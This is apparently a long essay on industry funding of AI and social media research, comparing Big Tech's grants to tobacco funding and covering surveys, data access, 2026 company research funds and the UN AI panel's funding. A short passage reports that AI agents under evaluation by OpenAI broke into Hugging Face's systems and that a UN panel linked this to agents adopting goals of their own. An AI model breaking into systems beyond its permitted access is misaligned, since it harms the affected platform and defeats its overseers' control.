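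This sample covers far more universities than the brothers' survey. A second person checked the coding of 20 authors and agreed in 85% of cases on whether the author had a company grant. In the United States 72% of faculty had industry funding, as did 69% in China, but only 38% in Europe. European professors were publishing at the same conference, so researchers can evidently do this work without company grants. That may change, because students' industry ties differed much less between regions. In Europe 65% of student authors had held an industry scholarship or internship, compared with 81% in the United States.

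Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted funded papers rather than people, using the funding statements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%.

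These figures are far lower than those from the surveys of faculty, but they count papers rather than people. A professor who won one company award in 2012 and has since published 50 papers funded by government grants would count as funded in a survey but add nothing to a count of recent company-funded papers. The count of papers is the better guide to who is paying for research now. It is a minimum, however, because authors do not always acknowledge their funders. It also leaves out NeurIPS, which was missing from the database.

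According to Gnewuch and Ruas, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company money may raise the profile of the researchers who get it, but companies may also choose people whose work would attract citations anyway. Summarizing earlier research, Gnewuch and Ruas also write that 59% of papers on AI's social implications in "top AI journals" had an author with ties to Big Tech. They appear to mean the 17 commentaries the Abdallas examined, which came from two general science journals.

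### What researchers with ties study

The team that wrote about industrial selection in 2025 has since compared industry ties with the content of research, though in social media research, not AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for funding from, collaboration with or employment by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted only ties from the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure.

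They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles contained any sign of a link to industry. The support was concentrated. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie, and the 10% of authors with the most support accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in these journals almost always had a tie. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeking out researchers who were already famous.

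Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the articles by their shared references into five topics. Industry ties were about as common in research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks as in the whole collection. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. A social media company has an obvious reason to prefer research on its users' mistakes to research on its product. In their 2025 paper, Bak-Coleman and colleagues had called this "industrial distraction" and compared it to Coca-Cola's funding of research that links obesity to a lack of exercise.

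Articles on sharing misinformation received half as many citations each as those on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar citation totals. A large number of articles can therefore make up for a lack of interest among other scientists. The study cannot show whether ties to companies led researchers to change topic or whether companies chose people who already worked on convenient topics. It also compares topics rather than conclusions, and a study of why people share false headlines may be correct.

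The team's 2025 paper gives only examples of possible influence on researchers' conclusions. In one, Meta's researchers studied the benefits of its platform for well-being and accepted results as significant at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold for ruling out chance. In another, Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 American election and found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of tests, the value rose to 0.076 and they treated the result as not significant. The corrected value would have passed the threshold in the well-being study. The choice of method can therefore affect whether a product appears to have an effect, but the comparison is weak evidence of bias because correcting for many tests is good practice.

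The 2026 study also suggests that counts based on public records are too low. The team checked the CVs of academics who had edited the articles and found that published funding statements and lists of awards captured only 14% of the years in which companies funded those editors. The editors are a small and senior group, so the figure may not apply to everyone. But if anything similar is true of AI researchers, the 9% that Gnewuch and Ruas found for 2022 is much too low.

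### The 2026 research funds

In 2026 AI companies began to offer large sums for social science research on the effects of their products. In June, Huamani reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, would put an initial $200 million into research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The following month, Anthropic described the research it wanted to fund in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026).

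The agenda has five priorities: how firms introduce AI, retraining, income support, giving workers a stake in the gains, and public investment. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million. Only institutions can apply. At that size, $200 million pays for between 7 and 40 projects, so a few research groups will receive most of the money. Anthropic says it struggled to manage many small grants in an earlier programme.

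The cigarette companies' research council mostly avoided research on the harms of smoking, whereas Anthropic is paying for research on a harm it expects its own products to cause. Some of the questions are even against its commercial interest, such as who would bear the cost of a tax on AI companies' returns or on the use of AI models. But in its priorities, Anthropic largely assumes that AI will disrupt work and asks how workers, firms and governments should adapt. The list has no obvious place for a study of whether companies should release such systems more slowly. Anthropic welcomes proposals outside its priorities but says it is more likely to fund those that fit them, which gives applicants a reason to adjust their proposals. Anthropic does not explain in the agenda who will choose the projects or whether it can review papers before publication.

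OpenAI's terms for a smaller programme are more explicit. In its request for proposals for an Economic Research Exchange, OpenAI (2026) offers a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to data on how people use its products, under a non-disclosure agreement. A year-long project would receive $115,000, but the data may be worth more to an economist, because only the company can provide them. Researchers keep their independence in study design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's own economists and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review is meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

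The first three of those are ordinary conditions for using private data. "Appropriate context" is much vaguer, and could cover anything from a missing caveat to a conclusion the company dislikes. In 2021 the brothers worried that grants to academics might have to pass the kind of public relations check that Google applied to its own scientists. OpenAI's review takes place before publication rather than when grants are awarded, and its terms do not mention public relations staff, but they do give the company a formal role in how outside academics present findings about its products.

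In September, OpenAI offered $5 million for research on how AI affects teenagers. According to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026), OpenAI will score proposals partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI companies or not. This could discourage applicants from tailoring their work to please the funder, but it does less to prevent industrial selection, since OpenAI still decides which applicants look credible.

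Several academics have objected to the new money. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science who co-wrote both papers on industry influence, published an essay about Anthropic's offer in September, *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (O'Connor, 2026). She asks what the "funding-starved social sciences" will lose by taking the money. In 2025, she and her co-authors did not call for a complete separation from industry, because working with companies can give academics data they could not otherwise get.

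Three days earlier, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans had published an opinion piece in the *New York Times*. *How should social science think about AI?* (Farrell, 2026) says the piece is about the growing role of AI companies in shaping academic research. In a passage quoted by Matias (2026), the three argue that public debate will be skewed if the industry pays for research while the US National Science Foundation no longer funds social science.

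They are concerned about the balance between funders, and the invented example shows why it matters. If a public funder supported 20 more of the researchers whom companies had passed over, the split would be even again, with 30 funded researchers and 80 papers for each approach. At the AI conferences that Gnewuch and Ruas studied, public and non-profit bodies funded about five times as many papers as companies did. Social scientists who lost their public grants would not have that funding to balance company money.

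## Where the comparison breaks, and what has come out since

Abdalla and Abdalla call their analogy "both polarizing and imperfect" but give two reasons for using it. First, historians have studied tobacco so thoroughly that readers can learn from the record what to look for in another industry. Second, people already dislike tobacco funding. Early readers of the paper became defensive and could not see how grants might sway research, but they engaged more critically once the brothers reminded them of tobacco.

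That dislike helps the argument when readers use it to check their own consistency. Anyone who thinks researchers can take Google's money and stay impartial should be able to explain why the same isn't true of Philip Morris's money, and there may be a good explanation.

People distrust tobacco money largely because of what the companies' own files revealed, but the brothers say they cannot prove anything similar about Big Tech. A reader who extends that distrust to Big Tech may also assume it is guilty of similar misconduct. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest comes close to this in *We've been here before!* (2026), where she cites the brothers' paper and asks why the technology industry should be any different from tobacco. Unlike the brothers, she writes that there is much to suggest AI companies are "knowingly" misleading people.

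The drug industry would have been a calmer comparison and in some ways a better one, though it probably would not have shocked the brothers' early readers. Its products do a great deal of good, yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that research funded by drug and device makers routinely reports higher effectiveness than other research. That is close to the brothers' main point, that funding can bias research even when no one intends harm.

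### Benefits, harms and middlemen

The brothers concede that most people think Big Tech has done more good than harm. The example of drugs suggests that research about a product can be compromised even when the product is good. The concession matters more for remedies, because a university that refuses Google's money may also lose data and collaborators, whereas it would lose little besides the money by refusing a tobacco company's. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) report in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly, said in 2026 that AI is neither inherently good nor bad.

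The harms of technology are also harder to trace. The brothers write that it is easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that Facebook's recommendation algorithms are hurting democracy. This is still true of social media, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain why experiments do not settle the matter. Researchers usually ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks, but depression or extremism that built up over years may not fade that quickly. People who leave also still live among its users, like a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. An experiment can therefore find little effect on individuals even if the effect on society is large. This is a reason to distrust reassuring results, but it does not show that the large effect exists.

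Some harms from AI are now much easier to trace. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

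The break-in also weakens another limit the brothers place on the comparison. They point out that technology companies are often only intermediaries, as when a company sells facial recognition to the police and the police decide whom to use it on. Cigarette companies are not intermediaries in this way, and neither was OpenAI in the Hugging Face break-in, because it was running the agents in its own evaluation and no customer had told them what to do. The limit still holds for most commercial uses of AI.

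### Companies that hold the evidence

According to Abdalla and Abdalla, it is nearly impossible to do critical work on systems that companies protect as trade secrets unless the companies grant access. Academics who want to do good must therefore expose themselves to a conflict of interest. The early studies of smoking didn't face this obstacle, because scientists could ask patients how much they smoked without the cigarette companies' permission.

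The comparison with tobacco understates Big Tech's control over the evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies generate and control the data that might lead to their regulation. They compare this to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had convincing legal reasons to keep it private.

Most social media companies gave researchers extensive data in the mid-2010s but began to restrict it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow what spread on its platforms, and X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month.

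When a company does share data, it decides what outsiders can study. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for their data and published several papers before anyone discovered that nearly half of the relevant users were missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that this was deliberate. They are more critical of Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 American election. During that study, Meta ran 63 temporary measures that reduced how much harmful content users saw, and the published papers did not disclose them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution.

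In a newer project with the Center for Open Science, Meta will give four laboratories data about teenage users but forbids them to ask what content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image issues saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The posts may have contributed to these issues, or teenagers who already worry about their bodies may look for such content, but the four laboratories cannot investigate which explanation is right.

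Most of this evidence concerns social media. Researchers can find many of a public chatbot's faults without the company's help, by typing questions into it. But they cannot see how millions of other people use it unless the company shares its data.

The brothers thought that smart legislation could force companies to let unaffiliated academics analyse their systems. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for such access, but in October 2025 Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought it was still unclear how effective it would be. Even with access, outsiders would have far less money than the companies. Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, most of it unrelated to studying harm. American federal grants for studying misinformation totalled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, about 0.6% of what Meta spent in that one year.

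### What insiders and leaks have revealed

No lawsuit had made the technology companies' files public when the Abdalla brothers wrote their paper. Insiders have since revealed a good deal, mostly about research the companies did themselves.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked documents showing that the company had extensively studied its platforms' harmful effects, including Instagram's effect on teenagers' mental health. In 2025 four Meta staff members gave Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children in its apps and virtual reality devices. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the staff members reported that Meta had deleted and edited evidence of harm. They also said its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data on children using the devices, to avoid trouble with regulators.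 Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

Privacy is a real reason not to keep data about children, and it could also explain some of the lawyers' advice. It explains less if the lawyers were worried about how regulators would interpret the findings. If the staff members are right, the advice resembles the work of Brown and Williamson's lawyers, who also tried to prevent inconvenient evidence from being created.

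Like the "positive tone" documents, the dispute over Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, was about what Google let its employees publish. She left in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said that Google fired her after she resisted its efforts to quash the research, whereas Google says she resigned. Google employees called her departure "a retaliatory fire", according to VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired her for refusing to retract "published work", but the paper didn't come out until March 2021.

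Much less has come out about academics outside the companies. The most relevant document is one from Google that leaked in October 2020. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reports that Google planned to use "academic allies" to push back against the European Commission's plans for more competition in digital advertising. The brothers' claim about receptive academics had lacked this kind of internal record. However, the plan was about competition policy, and the document does not establish that any academic went along with it or that Google's grants had produced the allies.

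Abdalla and Abdalla also cite William Fitzgerald, who used to work in policy and public relations at Google. The company had said its collaborations with academic institutions were "not driven by policy influence in any way". Fitzgerald disputed this and described a case in which he had intentionally used a professor to influence policy. His account is first-hand, but it covers only one case.

Abdalla told Williams that events had turned the paper from a theoretical one into a "practical, applied paper". His description fits company research better than university grants. The leaks are decent evidence that technology companies have found harms and kept quiet about them, but weak evidence on whether grants changed what professors wrote. That may be partly because leakers choose what to copy, and an employee worried about children's safety has little reason to copy files about faculty awards.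 The tobacco lawsuits, by contrast, opened millions of documents that nobody had picked for their interest.

### Why companies fund research, and what there is to doubt

Technology companies have reasons to fund universities that cigarette companies did not have. Abdalla acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that Google can use a better optimisation algorithm in its products, and said he could not claim that influence was the only reason for such funding. A company that pays for a student's doctorate may also find the student easier to hire. The paper mentions these motives only in passing.

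The differences between the two industries deserve more weight. The Council for Tobacco Research paid for basic cancer science that no cigarette company could sell, so its grants made sense mainly as public relations and legal defence. Google can use computer science research in its business, so its grants would make sense even if nobody at the company cared what academics thought of it. The amount Big Tech gives to computer science is therefore poor evidence that it wants to influence anyone. The faculty survey found no sign that companies single out ethicists for grants, which fits this reading. However, a professor can still depend on a grant whatever the company's motive for giving it.

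The other difference is that cigarette companies had a particular finding to attack, the link between smoking and lung cancer. AI ethics in 2020 had no comparably important finding, and its researchers were still arguing about what fairness means and which systems anyone should build. Abdalla called these open questions and said companies have an incentive to "help mold these answers" so that they have to change as little as possible.

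Influence of that kind would be harder to detect than the tobacco industry's. Barnes and Bero could count the reviews that found passive smoking harmless because that finding was a clear position on a question of fact. There is no similar way to count wrong answers to the question of whether fairness is a mathematical problem. A researcher may favour technical solutions because of company money or because they seem useful, and the published paper could be the same in either case.

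### "People know who pay them"

Academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial", according to Williams. The word suits the 2020 version better than the softened final one. Abdalla told Williams that he had liked his team at Google as an intern in 2017 and had not thought the company had a malicious plan, though he was concerned about how it operated.

Mohamed Abdalla often heard the criticism that "people know who pay them", so it is unfair to assume that they cannot be critical. Some researchers at technology companies do criticise their employers' products. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Abdalla replied that funding affects research in other fields even though everyone knows who is paying. He saw no reason to think that AI ethicists are less corruptible than other ethicists.

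In-house critics prove that company money does not silence everyone, but the brothers' claim is about a whole field. A few weeks after the interview, Gebru, one of the best-known critics inside a technology company, left Google, which made the example look less reassuring. Abdalla's reply is also incomplete, because the studies he relies on come from fields such as medicine and tobacco research and cannot show how large the effect is in AI ethics.

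How far peer review can be trusted depends partly on who the reviewers are. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that several academics with substantial funding from a technology company had edited or reviewed research relevant to that company. They also say that most reviewers and editors they have dealt with rarely consider industry ties when judging evidence.

Computer scientists have mostly chosen disclosure as the remedy. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to state their financial conflicts of interest for the first time. Such rules work only if people follow them. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received funding or fellowships from the company, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge its support. A grant need not pay for everything its holder writes, but a thousand researchers would normally publish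 far more than 472 papers. Some authors disclosed company funding and still declared that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues attribute this to the habits of the field and do not accuse these researchers of hiding anything.

### Separating researchers from the money

Even complete disclosure would leave the conflict in place. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore prefer sequestration, which means ending or sharply reducing financial relations between an industry and those who study it. They take the idea from Daniel Goldberg, who writes about conflicts of interest in public health. Universities would put AI ethics in a department separate from computer science, as they have separated bioethics from medicine. Computer scientists could still take company money for technical work, but Abdalla would not let anyone in the new department have a relationship with the companies.

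A sequestered department would be hard to staff, because nearly all the ethics professors in the survey whose histories were known had had some tie to Big Tech. A university could accept people with past ties and forbid new ones, but the brothers also argue that past exposure shapes what people believe. Abdalla, a former Google intern, would need this exemption himself. The department would also need company data, and without a law giving researchers access, its members could study only what the companies leave in public view.

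Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest stricter rules rather than a complete separation. They want journals to require independent ethical approval for company experiments on users, which journals now often waive, and to share a database of authors' conflicts of interest. They also suggest that governments could make companies publish internal research after a set time. Companies might respond by doing less research, so a weaker rule would require them only to say which experiments they had run.

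The brothers also list steps that universities and researchers could take immediately. Every researcher would post a full record of funding and past affiliations online, which would have prevented most of the "unknown" entries in the brothers' survey. Each university would publish its position on whether companies may fund individual researchers directly. Computer science departments would seek out people who disagree with them.

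Abdalla told Williams that many academics care about the issue, but that whoever acts first is the most likely to suffer, because they lose their funding. In the earlier invented example, companies funded 10 of the 50 researchers who ask whether anyone should deploy AI systems. If those 10 refused the grants on principle, their side would publish 50 papers instead of 60, and the share of papers about technical fixes would rise from 57% to 62%. Abdalla similarly argued in the podcast that if only scrupulous researchers refuse the money, their views die out, so it can make sense for them to take it.

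Some researchers have refused company funding anyway. Rediet Abebe said in December 2020, shortly before she became an assistant professor at Berkeley, she would not take funding from Google, and she called on senior academics to speak up, VentureBeat reported. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021 to do research free of Big Tech's influence. The MacArthur and Ford foundations were among its funders, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. Foundations can support an institute like this, but they are unlikely to replace company grants across a discipline.

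To solve the problem of going first, Abdalla proposed a central body that would manage industry funding for elite universities. Companies would pay into it but would no longer choose the recipients, so they could not favour researchers whose views suited them. They could still stop paying, as Imperial Tobacco did in Toronto. Taxes would remove that threat, and the brothers hope that tax reform will one day free public institutions from the need for outside funding. Abdalla expected senior computer scientists with ties to industry to resist the central body. He told Williams that it could be done, but that he was not optimistic that it would be.

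### The UN's AI panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI has faced the same questions about money, although it was meant to be independent from the start. Its members come from the private sector as well as universities, government and civil society, according to the UN's *Panel Members*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that the document establishing the panel did not specify how its rules of procedure would be decided. The UN's panels on climate and biodiversity each have a plenary of all member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

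The panel's funding was just as vague. Member states asked the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources. A journalist at a UN press conference asked him how an organisation with no money would do that, and he answered that there would be many possibilities of finding funding. The panel's preliminary report later listed the panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector.

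In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues complained that the report gave no amounts or conditions for this money and no declarations of the members' own interests. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", but that the public should not have to take the panel's independence on trust.

On 21 September the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

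Ties to a company's funders are less direct than a grant from the company, and the brief hardly favoured OpenAI. According to the UN, the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. But donors can influence which subjects a panel chooses without softening its findings. Tucker and colleagues had already asked why the preliminary report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms of existing systems, a ranking that matched the research interests of some prominent members. Money from a donor with the same interests could reinforce that ranking even if every finding is sound.

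It is also getting harder to tell which money is independent of the industry. The charity Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. The brothers' survey would not have counted a grant like Redwood's as a financial tie, because Coefficient Giving is not one of their 14 companies.

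Tucker and colleagues want the panel to follow the European Medicines Agency, which publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. They also propose a standing committee that could exclude members from decisions in which they have a stake, and a common pool for donations so that no donor's money pays for a particular report. Their article ends by disclosing that Virginia Dignum, a co-author, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and that the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network.
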